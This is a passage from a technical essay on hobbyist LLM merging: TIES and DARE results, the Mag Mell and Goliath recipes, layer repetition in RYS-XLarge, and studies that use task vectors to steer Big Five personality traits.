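TIES looks like the safer choice for two parents, the most common case for hobbyists, but its merges hardly differ from the base. Hitit and colleagues kept only the largest 10% of each parent's changes and multiplied the merged result by 0.1, settings they had chosen in earlier trials. Their formula for TIES also divides by the total number of parents, while the method described above divides only by the number that agree. With their formula and the 0.1 multiplier, the toy role-play parent's change of 0.8 would shrink to 0.04, even with half the changes kept. A merge this close to the base is unlikely to lose much general knowledge or to pick up either parent's voice.

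More elaborate methods did worse. TSV-Merge, which splits each task vector into its main directions before recombining them, lost 2.36 points on average with twelve parents. Iso-C, which adds up the task vectors and then makes the main directions of the sum equally strong, lost 5.36 points. Both also moved the models several times further from the base than task arithmetic did.

*Souper-Model* (2025) also supports simpler methods, reporting that averaging carefully chosen models was more stable than TIES and DARE, which caused severe losses in areas such as tool use (a model's ability to call other programs). *MergeBench* (2025), however, found that pruning the task vectors helped merged models retain knowledge, as did tuning the merge weights.

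Part of the disagreement may come from how long the parents were trained. *Are We Merging the Right Models?* varied this and found that plain averaging gave its best results with undertrained parents, TIES and DARE-TIES with overfitted ones (which had learned their training data too closely), and task arithmetic with parents in between. The paper's explanation is that overfitted parents differ more from each other, so TIES and DARE-TIES have more conflicts to resolve. Some role-play fine-tunes may well be overfitted, if their makers trained them hard on a small collection of stories, but a hobbyist who downloads one seldom knows whether it is.

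None of these comparisons measured tone, but their results on knowledge and skills suggest that plain task arithmetic is the better starting point. Anyone who uses TIES or DARE should compare the result with a plain task arithmetic merge.

### Reading a recipe: Mag Mell R1

Mag Mell, a 12-billion-parameter model for fiction and role-play, shows how hobbyists combine these methods. Its maker, inflatebot, published the full recipe in *MN-12B-Mag-Mell-R1*. The recipe uses SLERP to merge six fine-tunes of Mistral Nemo into three models that inflatebot calls specialists: Hero for role-play, Monk for intelligence and Deity for prose. It then merges the specialists with DARE-TIES.

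| | Hero | Monk | Deity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main parent | Chronos-Gold | Bophades | Gutenberg v4 |
| Second parent | Sunrose | Wissenschaft | Magnum v2.5 KTO |
| Second parent's average share | 36% | 36% | 16% |
| Density | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Merge weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Merge weight ÷ density | 1.11 | 0.71 | 1.4 |

The SLERP stage varies the mix from layer to layer. For Hero and Monk, the second parent's share rises from 0.1 in the first layer to 0.6 in the middle, then falls back to 0.1 in the last. For Deity, it starts and ends at 0 and never exceeds 0.25, so Deity is largely Gutenberg throughout.

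In the final stage, `merge_method: dare_ties` selects random dropping followed by a sign election. The `base_model` setting names the checkpoint, here a version of Mistral Nemo prepared for the ChatML chat format, that mergekit subtracts from each of the six specialists to get its task vector. The task vector contains every difference between the specialist and that checkpoint, so if a specialist started from a different version of Nemo, its task vector includes the difference between the versions as well as the effects of its role-play or prose training.

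Density is the share of changes that DARE keeps, or 1 − p. Hero keeps 90% of its changes, Monk 70% and Deity 50%, so all three drop much less than the 90% or more that Yu and colleagues dropped. People have been unsure whether TIES applies a density of its own when combined with DARE. In *What is the density for TIES when using DARE*, syGOAT asked the maker of another merge, who had assumed that both used the same density but hadn't checked. Arcee's documentation describes `dare_ties` as random pruning plus the sign election, which leaves no second trim to set.

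The merge weight controls how much each specialist contributes. Because DARE enlarges the changes it keeps, each one is scaled by the merge weight divided by the density, as shown in the last row of the table. Deity, the prose specialist, has a lower merge weight than Hero and acts on fewer of the model's weights, but each of its surviving changes enters at 1.4 times its original size, compared with 1.11 for Hero's.

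The Mag Mell recipe leaves out `normalize`, the setting that determines whether mergekit uses the merge weights as written or rescales them as proportions. For a linear merge, NVIDIA quotes the line of code that divides the weights by their sum. Dividing 1, 0.5 and 0.7 by 2.2 would leave Hero at 0.45, Monk at 0.23 and Deity at 0.32, diluting every specialist. Without normalising, Hero goes in at full strength. Arcee's documentation from that period makes normalising the default for linear merges and refers to the same settings for the other methods, without giving a separate default for `dare_ties`. Mergekit's code does set a default for each method, and for `dare_ties` it is probably off, in which case Mag Mell's weights apply as written. A maker can avoid the doubt by adding a line to the recipe that sets `normalize`.

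The same ambiguity appears in a paper by Hitit and colleagues. Their formula for task arithmetic adds up all the task vectors at full strength, but in their discussion they describe the method as effectively averaging them. With twelve parent models, the sum is twelve times the average.

The remaining line, `tokenizer_source: base`, gives Mag Mell the base model's tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model reads. According to the same documentation, this setting also made mergekit linearly merge the tables that turn those pieces into numbers and back. If so, mergekit did not apply DARE-TIES to these tables, which are two of the model's largest matrices.

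Inflatebot writes that the settings were chosen to reduce interference between the three specialists. At these densities, random dropping can reduce it only a little, because wherever all three specialists changed a weight, a change from Hero still overlaps with one from Monk or Deity about 77% of the time. The sign election has to handle the remaining interference.

Mag Mell's recipe is documented, but the claims about the result are impressions. Citing "our testing", inflatebot credits the model with "worldbuilding capabilities unlike any model in its class", striking metaphors and few stock phrases. The makers also evaluated each specialist in its own area before the final merge, but published no scores or sample replies. The advice on sampling settings, the note that the model was "fairly stable up to 10K", and the report that early versions leaked tokens come from the same informal use.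 Such testing can catch a broken model and may well pick out a good one, but it can't show that DARE-TIES helped, because inflatebot reports no merge of the same specialists by plain task arithmetic.

### How recipes have grown

Mag Mell has since become an ingredient itself. A recipe that was online in 2026, by Vortex5, in *Celestial-Queen-12B*, uses it twice in five merges:

1. A method called `saef` combines Mag Mell with three other models.
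2. The same method combines three different models.
3. `nearswap` brings a further model, MegaMoon-Karcher, into the result of step 1.
4. `nearswap` brings Mag Mell into the result of step 2.
5. `karcher` joins the results of steps 3 and 4.

Arcee now supports such chains with mergekit-multi, which runs several merges from one file and lets later steps use the results of earlier ones. In Arcee's current list of methods, `nearswap` interpolates where two models' weights are similar, and `karcher` finds a kind of average on a curved surface. The list doesn't include `saef`, which has settings named "paradox", "strength", "boost" and "modes", so anyone repeating the merge needs the maker's code as well as the recipe, as with the home-made method behind Slimaki-Tavern.

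Celestial-Queen took only slightly more merges to make than Mag Mell, which took four, but it has more ancestors. Its recipe lists eight models, and at least some of them are merges, including Mag Mell, which has six parents. No step in the recipe specifies a common base for computing task vectors, so DARE-TIES contributes only through Mag Mell.

Some of the recipe's apparent precision has no effect. For two models, `karcher` computes the midpoint of the arc between them, which is also what SLERP gives at t = 0.5. For closely related models, this is almost exactly the plain average. The recipe allows up to 1,000 iterations to find the midpoint to within a billionth, then saves the result in bfloat16, which is far less precise.

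Vortex5 recommends the model for storytelling and "emotion-forward interaction" but gives no test results. Readers also can't tell from the recipe how much of Mag Mell remains in the model, because Mag Mell enters at two points through two different methods and later steps blend both contributions again.

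## Stacking layers from different models

Layer stacking copies whole layers from one or more models into a longer sequence, so the merged model is deeper than its parents, whereas the methods described so far keep the size the same. The copied weights are left unchanged rather than averaged, so there are no merge weights to set. In Mergekit, the method is called `passthrough`, and the recipe is mostly a list of layer ranges. Hobbyists call the resulting models frankenmerges.

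Stacking avoids the interference that comes from adding two parent models' changes to the same weight, but it gives some layers input unlike anything they received in training.

### Goliath 120B, range by range

The best-known stack is Goliath 120B, which OpenRouter's *Goliath 120B* (2023) dates to 10 November 2023. It combines layers from Xwin, a general assistant, and Euryale, a role-play model, both fine-tuned from the 80-layer Llama 2 70B. Its maker, alpindale, lists nine layer ranges in *Goliath 120B* and thanks Undi95, who made Toppy, for help with the ratios. Mergekit counts layers from 0 and leaves out the last number of a range, so "0–16" means layers 0 to 15.

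| Parent | Range | Layers copied | Steps back at the join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xwin | 0–16 | 16 | – |
| Euryale | 8–24 | 16 | 8 |
| Xwin | 17–32 | 15 | 7 |
| Euryale | 25–40 | 15 | 7 |
| Xwin | 33–48 | 15 | 7 |
| Euryale | 41–56 | 15 | 7 |
| Xwin | 49–64 | 15 | 7 |
| Euryale | 57–72 | 15 | 7 |
| Xwin | 65–80 | 15 | 7 |

Goliath has 137 layers, made up of two ranges of 16 and seven of 15. Each layer of Llama 2 70B has about 0.856 billion weights, so the 137 layers have 117.2 billion. The tables that turn words into numbers and back add another half a billion, for a total of about 118 billion, which matches Goliath's model card.

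Xwin supplies 76 of the layers and Euryale 61. Goliath doesn't contain any layer twice, because the ranges taken from each parent never overlap, but 57 of the 80 positions in the original sequence occur once in Xwin's version and once in Euryale's. The first eight and last eight positions occur only in Xwin's version, which is why alpindale expected Goliath to work best with the Vicuna prompt format, although it also accepts Alpaca's.

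Goliath passes each piece of text through 137 layers instead of 80, so it needs about 1.7 times as much computation, and its weights take up about 236 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. People copied the design despite these demands. *miquliz 120b GGUF* credits Goliath's configuration file for its recipe, which uses the same layer ranges with two other parents, a leaked Mistral AI model called miqu and the role-play model lzlv.

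### Why a layer can accept unfamiliar input

At Goliath's first join, the output of Xwin's layer 15 goes into Euryale's layer 8, which received only the output of Euryale's layer 7 during training. The model still works, partly because of how layers pass on information.

For each piece of text, Llama 2 70B carries a list of 8,192 numbers from layer to layer. A layer doesn't replace this list. It reads the list, computes an adjustment and adds the adjustment to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. If x₀ is the list at the start and fₖ is the adjustment that layer k computes, then

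xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + fₖ(xₖ)

and the list that leaves Xwin's layer 15 is

x₁₆ = x₀ + f₀(x₀) + f₁(x₁) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Euryale's layer 8 normally receives the starting list plus eight adjustments, but in Goliath it receives the starting list plus sixteen. The first eight come from Xwin layers closely related to Euryale's own, so the list probably still contains most of what layer 8 needs, along with eight adjustments it never received in Euryale. Llama's layers also rescale the list to a standard size before using it, so the extra adjustments don't make their input too large. If layer 8 computes a poor adjustment, the rest of the list is still passed on to later layers.

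David Noel Ng, a developer, thinks this explains only part of Goliath's success. Ng (2026) points out in *LLM Neuroanatomy* that the residual stream helps show why a model can lose a layer, since later layers already receive what earlier ones wrote. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues removed up to half the layers of some open-weight models, with a little fine-tuning afterwards, before scores on question-answering tests fell much. Sending a later layer's output back into an earlier layer is stranger, because no layer receives such input in training. Ng found Goliath's performance decent but no breakthrough, and was astonished that it worked at all.

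Ng later proposed an explanation in *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?* (2026). Early layers turn words into an internal representation of meaning, and late layers turn it back into words. The layers in between read and write that same representation, so they can work with each other's output. To test for such a representation, Ng ran 64 sentences, on eight topics in eight languages, through four models. In the middle layers, sentences on the same topic in different languages resembled each other more than sentences on different topics in the same language. Language mattered more near the input and output.

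The gap was small. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, the average similarities were 0.902 and 0.891. The experiment also didn't directly measure how well one layer's output suits another's input. Still, the explanation fits Goliath's design, which goes through the first and last eight positions only once.

A common base still matters when stacking layers from different models. Separately trained models usually encode information differently in the residual stream, so a layer from one would not process the other's values correctly. Goliath's parents avoid this problem because both come from Llama 2. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), which uses an evolutionary search to find good layer orders, nevertheless presents freedom from the need for a common base as an advantage of stacking over averaging.

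### Repeating the layers of one model

Goliath mixes layers from its parents and has more layers than either of them. Between late 2023 and mid-2024, Ng tested the effect of added depth alone by making a single model run some of its layers twice, and published the results in March 2026.

Ng describes each variant with a pair of numbers (i, j). The model runs layers 0 to j − 1, jumps back to layer i and continues to the end, so layers i to j − 1 run twice. In a nine-layer model, (2, 7) gives the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8. An 80-layer model has 3,240 such pairs. To search them on two gaming graphics cards, Ng needed tests with very short answers and settled on two:

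- **Arithmetic.** The model had to guess the answers to 16 hard problems, such as the cube root of a 14-digit number, without any working. It got partial credit for answers that were nearly right.
- **Emotion.** In scenarios from a benchmark called EQ-Bench, the model had to estimate how strongly a person would feel certain emotions.

For Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, the best pair was (45, 52), which repeats layers 45 to 51. This increases the model from 80 layers to 87 and from 72 billion parameters to 78 billion. Ng repeated the same layers in calme-2.1-qwen2-72b, a fine-tune of that model, and named the result RYS-XLarge, for "repeat your self". It took first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six tests. Ng reports the changes in score as percentages of the original scores. The last column gives them in points.

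| Test | RYS-XLarge | Relative change | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 79.96 | −2.05% | −1.7 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 58.77 | +2.51% | +1.4 |
| MATH Level 5 (competition maths) | 38.97 | +8.16% | +2.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.90 | +2.58% | +0.5 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 23.72 | +17.72% | +3.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 49.20 | +0.31% | +0.2 |
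| Average | 44.75 | +2.61% | +1.1 |

The best result among 3,240 variants on a short test will be partly due to luck. But Ng didn't use any of the six leaderboard tests to choose the pair, so the higher average is reasonable evidence that repeating these layers helped this model. The 17.72% gain on MuSR is less impressive than it looks because the original score was only about 20. The loss on IFEval is also small, but it is relevant to role-play because a character description is a set of instructions.

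Ng also tried repeating single middle layers, which almost always made the model worse, often much worse. Ng concludes that several neighbouring layers work together as a circuit, so repeating one layer is useless, while repeating the whole circuit gives the model a second attempt. A scan of GLM-4.7, a newer Chinese model, seems to support this. Repeating a block that started at layer 35 improved arithmetic only if the block ended between about layers 43 and 46, and repeating the same region brought no gain on the emotion test. The circuit is still an interpretation, because these results show which repetitions raise a score but not what any layer in the block computes.

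In *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?*, Ng reports that repeating layers also works in other models of different sizes, and that the layers worth repeating are the language-independent middle ones.

Researchers disagree about where and when repeating layers helps. *CircuitProbe* (2026) reports that repetition improved models with fewer than 3 billion parameters by 0.4% to 10.0%, but made models with 7 billion or more worse. On the paper's 250-question tests, a gain of 0.4% is one question. Ng's original experiments showed the opposite. No repeated block helped across tasks in smaller models, but there were clear gains at 72 billion parameters. The choice of blocks may explain some of the difference, because *CircuitProbe* predicts which blocks will help from statistics of the model's internal changes, while Ng tried every pair of start and end layers.

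In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) often got better results by duplicating the initial layers, which Ng says breaks a model, but they duplicated only the attention part of each layer. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) is closer to Ng's account. It studies models that became deeper during training and finds that repeating their middle blocks improves reasoning. When the researchers trained one of six four-layer blocks to repeat, the third and fourth were consistently among the best. The middle is therefore a reasonable place to start when repeating layers in a new model, but finding the exact block requires testing.

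### Changes of character without new weights

Ng also chatted with many of the variants. The good ones seemed slightly sharper and more natural, though Ng admits this may have been imagination. Some of the bad ones stuttered or got stuck in loops. One wrote "Let's act like cowboys! Yeehaw!" for no apparent reason, then produced pages of "hahaha" mixed with cowboy references and never recovered.

All these variants had the same weights as the normal model. Ng speculates that repeating a "creativity" circuit overwhelmed one for social appropriateness, but ran no experiment to find either circuit. The observations are informal, and Ng doesn't say which layers the cowboy model repeated, how many conversations it had or whether it behaved this way every time. A model that can only giggle has broken down and is far from having a stable new personality. The anecdote does show that a model's manner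 can change startlingly without new training or a second parent model.

A usable stack also suggests that repeating layers can change a model's voice without a second model. mlabonne built the 140-layer *Meta-Llama-3-120B-Instruct* from seven overlapping 20-layer ranges of Llama 3 70B Instruct, an ordinary assistant. The first and last ten layers occur once and the other sixty twice. The model card describes the result as "quite unhinged" but praises its writing style. The model makes typing errors, tends to use capital letters and struggles with tasks other than creative writing. If mlabonne had stacked the assistant with a role-play model and got the same voice, people would probably have credited the role-play model.

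Spelling mistakes may be another effect of stacking itself. In a forum discussion in late 2023, users complained that Goliath made them unusually often, and one thought Venus 120B, a similar stack, made fewer. Nobody in the discussion reported a count.

### Separating depth from the choice of parents

A stack of different models can therefore differ from its parents because it is deeper, because it mixes their layers, or both. The Venus series is the closest hobbyists have to a comparison, because one person built several versions and described how each behaved.

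The original Venus 120B was made to test whether Goliath's method worked with more than two parents. In the card reproduced in *Venus 120b v1.0 4.25bpw h6 exl2*, its maker judged it comparable to Goliath, but with longer replies and slightly less creative prose. It also needed a lower temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. The maker attributed the longer replies and less creative prose to the parent models, for example to SynthIA's training on long chains of reasoning, and called all these observations anecdotal. Version 1.2, described in *Venus 120b*, interleaves a single model with itself. The table also covers two smaller versions. One comes from the *Venus 103b* card for version 1.1, and nsfwthrowitaway69 describes the other as version 1.2 in *Venus 103b*.

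| Model | Layers | Parents | The maker's impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus 120B v1.0 | 140 | Euryale, Nous-Hermes, SynthIA | Longer replies and less creative prose than Goliath |
| Venus 120B v1.2 | 140 | lzlv only | Follows instructions better than v1.0 and v1.1; the maker's favourite at the time |
| Venus 103B v1.1 | 120 | Euryale, SynthIA, Xwin | More talkative characters and more resistance to explicit content than v1.0; sometimes misses small details |
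| Venus 103B v1.2 | 120 | Euryale, GOAT-Storytelling | The most creative of the 103B merges; no "censorship issues"; sometimes leaves quotation marks open |

Of the two 140-layer models, the maker preferred the one with a single parent, lzlv. That is weak evidence against the idea that good stacks need a mixture of parents. Lzlv wasn't among the parents of v1.0, so the maker may just have liked lzlv better. DeepInfra's *lzlv_70b_fp16_hf* also describes lzlv as itself a merge of several Llama 2 70B fine-tunes for role-play and creative work.

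The two 120-layer models give better evidence that the choice of parent models matters. Both contain Euryale, and replacing SynthIA and Xwin with a storytelling model coincided with more creative prose and less reluctance. Depth can't explain the difference because it is the same in both models, but the order of the layers might, as might the expectations of the maker, who knew which model was which.

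Goliath's own parents would allow a much cleaner experiment. It needs six models, three of which already exist:

| | Xwin only | Euryale only | Both parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 layers | Xwin | Euryale | Blocks from each parent, every position used once |
| 137 layers | Xwin in all nine ranges | Euryale in all nine ranges | Goliath |

Comparing the models in the bottom row shows the effect of blending, because all three have the same depth and the same joins. If readers couldn't tell unlabeled text by Goliath from text by the all-Xwin stack, then Euryale's 61 layers contributed little to Goliath's voice. Comparing the models in a column shows the effect of depth. Building the all-Xwin stack only requires changing the model name in four of the nine ranges.

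*Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) builds stacks like the one in the top right cell. It takes layers 1 to i from an aligned model, which has been trained further to act as an assistant, and all later layers from the base model it came from. Each layer position occurs once, so only the choice of parent for each layer can change the output. The paper uses these stacks to study how varied a model's output is.

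The same design would also test Gryphe's theory that one parent can process the prompt while another writes the reply. A maker could join the early layers of an instruct model to the late layers of a role-play model, then build a second model with the parents swapped. If the theory is right, the first should follow directions like the instruct model and write like the role-play model, and the second should follow directions like the role-play model and write like the instruct model. *Fine, I'll Merge It Myself* (2025), which automates the search for stacks, offers the intuition that keeping layers whole may suit parents with complementary skills, while blending weights may suit similar parents.

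### Repairing the joins

A maker can try to fix the mismatch at the joins with some training. RYS-XLarge has only one join, where the output of layer 51 goes back into layer 45. Ng hypothesizes that fine-tuning just the two layers on either side of such a join would be enough. This would also save memory, because a program can run the same stored layer twice and only the retrained layers would need separate copies. Repeating layers still takes more computation and more working memory for the text. Goliath can't save memory this way because none of its layers occurs twice.

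Ng hasn't tested the idea, but cites models that other people made by fine-tuning RYS-XLarge. In early 2026 four of these held the top four places on the leaderboard, with averages from 50.77 to 52.08, compared with 44.75 for RYS-XLarge itself. Ng suspects that the training repaired the join. But the same training could equally have raised the scores of the original 80-layer model, and Ng also says that some entries on the leaderboard had trained on the test questions. Giving the 80-layer and 87-layer models the same fine-tuning would show whether the deeper one gains more.

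Gromov and colleagues also use a small amount of fine-tuning to "heal" models after removing layers, so a little training could plausibly repair a join. For a role-play stack, though, the choice of training text matters. Fine-tuning on polite assistant conversations could repair the joins but weaken the voice the maker wanted from the stack. A fair comparison with a stack built from one parent model would give both stacks the same training.

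## Testing tone and personality: what the blend sounds like

The makers of Goliath, MythoMax and Mag Mell mostly report impressions of how their models sound. To test whether a merge carries over a parent's personality, researchers need parent models with known personalities and a way to score both the parents and the merged models. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) had both in *Personality Vector*. They trained their own parent models on the Big Five, the broad traits many psychologists use to describe personality: Openness (curiosity and imagination), Conscientiousness (organisation and self-discipline), Extraversion, Agreeableness and Neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset).

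### Ten parents with known personalities

Sun and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is already an assistant, as their base model. They fine-tuned it ten times, once for the high end and once for the low end of each trait. Each run used 10,000 dialogues from the Big5-Chat collection and took about 40 minutes on two data-centre graphics cards. They then subtracted the base model's weights from those of each fine-tuned model to get ten task vectors, which they call personality vectors. They repeated the main experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

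One of their two measures is a questionnaire, the 44-item Big Five Inventory. They told the model to imagine being a real person, let it answer each question in its own words, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. To check the scoring, they had ten people rate 400 of the same answers. The human ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.92, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is no linear relation.

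The other measure is word use. Each model wrote a 300-word introduction of itself, and the program LIWC-22 measured how often it used different kinds of words. For each trait, Sun and colleagues chose five kinds, scaled each from 0 to 1, and averaged them. This measure is crude because the Agreeableness list includes negative emotion alongside friendship and politeness, and the formula adds all five with the same sign, so using more negative emotion words would raise a model's Agreeableness score.

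The table gives the questionnaire scores of the unmodified model and of the two fine-tunes for each trait.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned high | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
| Unmodified | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| Fine-tuned low | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |

The training worked for every trait, but some traits had more room to change than others. Llama already scored high for Agreeableness (4.24), as one might expect of an assistant, so training it to be more agreeable added only 0.45 points, while training it to be disagreeable lowered its score by 2.91. Adding a warm parent to an instruct model may therefore barely change its score on this questionnaire, even if its writing becomes warmer.

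### Turning one trait up or down

Sun and colleagues made 200 merged models by adding each of the ten vectors to the base model at twenty merge weights from 0.1 to 2.0. Each trait's questionnaire score had a correlation above 0.9 with the merge weight. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, compared with 3.0 to 4.2 for a competing method that boosts or suppresses individual units while the model runs.

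Merge weights above 1 made the trait stronger than it was in the fine-tuned parent. With the low-Agreeableness vector at a weight of 1, the model wrote that it was "only interested in people who can help me achieve my goal". At a weight of 2, it wrote that it would "discard you like the trash you are".

The questionnaire barely measures this escalation. The low-Agreeableness parent already scores 1.33 on a scale with a minimum of 1, so doubling its task vector can lower the score by at most a third of a point. The high-Openness parent already scores the maximum of 5.0, so its score cannot rise. A role-play user would immediately notice the difference between a selfish character and an abusive one, and the model's text is better evidence of that difference than the score.

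In *Fusian*, Chen and Pan (2026) set the harder task of hitting an exact target, such as 78%, rather than just moving in the right direction. They used Qwen3-14B and the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a questionnaire that places people between four pairs of opposites, such as Thinking and Feeling. Scaling a personality vector worked much less well than in the original experiment. The results' correlation with the target averaged 0.62, and for Intuition it was −0.15, so asking for more of that trait tended, if anything, to produce less.

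Chen and Pan's own method uses a single training run to produce adapters that express a trait more weakly or more strongly. They save a copy of a LoRA adapter after every training update and test each copy with the questionnaire, then keep ten copies whose scores are spread evenly over the range. A small network learns by trial and error which weighted average of the ten adapters comes closest to a requested percentage. The table gives the average difference between the target and the result, in percentage points, and the correlation between the two.

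| Method, all on Qwen3-14B | Average miss | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed persona prompt with a percentage | 23.28 | 0.08 |
| Scaled personality vector | 11.36 | 0.62 |
| Saved adapter nearest to the target | 10.18 | 0.69 |
| Fusian | 6.79 | 0.88 |

Fusian had an advantage in the final comparison because Chen and Pan used the same 50-item questionnaire to reward the network during training. They describe the personality vector's merge weight as a manual setting and don't explain how they chose it for each target. The method also handles only one pair of opposites at a time.

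The training record is more useful to someone merging by hand, because it shows how unevenly a trait can grow. On the Feeling scale, one adapter scored 61% after three updates and another 51% after six. The score reached about 96% by update 38 but did not reach 100% until update 119. When Chen and Pan replaced the trained network with a plain blend of the two nearest adapters, the average error rose from 5 points to 10.

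Chen and Pan illustrate the result with replies to someone who has botched a presentation. At 20% Feeling, the model replies that "Failure is just data for improvement", while at 80% it sends "a big hug". The difference in tone is plain, but Chen and Pan chose these examples and didn't score tone separately from the questionnaire.

### Five traits at once

A character needs more than one trait, so Sun and colleagues also merged five vectors into the base at once, one for each trait, in all 32 combinations of high and low. They kept each merge weight between 0.1 and 0.4 because the models followed instructions worse when the five weights totaled more than 2. This gave 128 models for each merging method. The table shows the correlation between each trait's intended and measured strength, averaged over the five traits.

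| Method | Llama, questionnaire | Llama, word use | Qwen, questionnaire | Qwen, word use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 0.575 | 0.180 | 0.548 | 0.192 |
| Task arithmetic with DARE | 0.646 | 0.304 | 0.613 | 0.242 |
| TIES | 0.577 | 0.209 | 0.313 | 0.103 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.623 | 0.282 | 0.608 | 0.248 |
| Prompt with adjectives | 0.834 | 0.289 | 0.883 | 0.364 |
| Prompt with full descriptions | 0.888 | 0.194 | 0.922 | 0.186 |

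On the questionnaire, every merge did clearly worse than a prompt that simply lists adjectives for the desired personality, with "very" or "a bit" in front to set the strength. This is weaker evidence against merging than it looks, because the adjectives stay in the model's context while it answers, and the questions cover much the same qualities. For example, a model that has just been told it is very talkative can easily answer that it is outgoing.

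Word use gives a fairer comparison, because the instruction to write about oneself doesn't mention any trait. The best Llama merge and the adjective prompt nearly tied, at 0.304 and 0.289, but with Qwen the prompt led by 0.364 to 0.248. Giving the model a full description of each trait, written by ChatGPT, improved the questionnaire results for both models but worsened the word-use results, so better questionnaire results don't guarantee writing that fits the personality better.

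All the word-use correlations are low. A correlation of 0.3 means the intended personality accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the scores. This may be partly because the scores are crude averages of word categories, but the results are little evidence that any of these methods gives fine control over how a model writes.

The correlation fell from above 0.9 for one trait to about 0.58 for five, which Sun and colleagues attribute to interference between the vectors. That is plausible, but the two experiments also used very different merging strengths, up to 2.0 for a single vector and no more than 0.4 for each of the five. If the scores are equally noisy, a narrower range of strengths lowers the correlation even without interference. Merging one vector at 0.1 to 0.4 and computing the same correlation would separate the two causes.

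The benefit of DARE is also harder to explain than they suggest. They say that dropping half of each vector's changes at random reduces the overlap between vectors. But DARE enlarges the changes it keeps, so the expected sum of the five vectors stays the same. They also chose the drop rate by trying five values and comparing how well the resulting personalities matched the intended ones, but they didn't tune plain task arithmetic this way. Still, DARE improved all four averages for both plain task arithmetic and TIES, which is the best evidence so far that it can help with tone. TIES alone did no better than plain task arithmetic on the Llama questionnaire, and much worse with Qwen.

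### Why subtracting a trait doesn't produce its opposite

Subtracting a vector that makes a model more extraverted might make the model more introverted, and subtracting a low-Extraversion vector might make it more outgoing. Sun and colleagues tested this with a merge weight of −1. They report that subtracting a high-trait vector reduced the trait score and that subtracting a low-trait vector increased it, but their figures support only the first claim.

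| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| High-trait vector subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Low-trait vector subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

All ten subtractions lowered the score. Subtracting low Openness lowered it from 4.24 to 3.44, and subtracting low Agreeableness made the model less agreeable. Among the low-trait subtractions, Extraversion had the smallest drop, from 2.80 to 2.75.

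The vectors carry some information about direction, because subtracting the low vector always left a higher score than subtracting the high one. Averaged over the table, subtracting a vector lowered the score by about 1.0 point. The drop was about 0.45 points smaller with the low vector and 0.45 points larger with the high one, so the general loss was roughly twice as large as the effect of the trait.

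The similarity between the vectors suggests where the general loss comes from. Sun and colleagues report cosine similarities above 0.3 across the ten vectors. Two vectors that did nothing except push one trait in opposite directions would have a negative similarity, so the high and low fine-tunes must have learned a good deal in common. Write c for the common part and d for the part that separates high from low:

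τ_high = c + d and τ_low = c − d

If the two vectors are equally long and their similarity is 0.3, the common part, c, makes up 65% of each one's squared length, and the trait part, d, makes up 35%. Subtracting the high vector adds −c − d to the base, and subtracting the low one adds −c + d. Both subtractions reverse the trait part as intended, but they also subtract the common part from the base.

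The fine-tunes probably share the manner of the Big5-Chat dialogues, in which a person with feelings and opinions chats about everyday life. Subtracting it brought back disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", even though the prompt had told the model to imagine being a real person. GPT-4o's instructions define a score of 1 as not having the trait at all and 3 as neutral. An answer that denies having any feelings may well score low on every trait, which would help explain why Neuroticism fell along with the other traits. Sun and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the shared part, and suggest that negation also damaged the model's general ability to hold a conversation.

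Ilharco and colleagues had more success subtracting toxicity from GPT-2, but they only needed the toxic output to stop, while a maker who wants the opposite of a trait needs something to replace it. The side effect is especially unwelcome in role-play, because the model breaks character when it stops to explain that it is an AI.

### Subtracting one parent from its opposite

The common part disappears if one fine-tune is subtracted from the other instead of from the base:

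τ_high − τ_low = (c + d) − (c − d) = 2d

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built their vectors this way in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on pairs of datasets that give the same kind of answers in opposite styles, such as concise and verbose, then used the difference between the two resulting models as a style vector. Sun and colleagues had matching pairs for all five traits, but subtracted each vector separately.

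Wang and colleagues also measure tone more directly than a personality questionnaire does. They measure a reply's length by the number of words and word fragments, the difficulty of its vocabulary by syllables per word, and the complexity of its sentences by the distance between grammatically linked words. They use trained classifiers to score sentiment and politeness.

Their example is a request for two adjectives that describe a teacher. The two fine-tuned parents averaged 1.60 and 1.94 syllables per word, and a blend between them averaged 1.76. Extrapolating past the simpler parent lowered the average to 1.12 and produced a teacher who is "usually smart and caring". Extrapolating past the harder parent raised it to 2.31 and produced "an exemplary pedagogue" with "erudition and pedagogical efficacy". Sun and colleagues got the same exaggeration with merge weights above 1, but it is easier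 to see in syllable counts because they have no upper limit.

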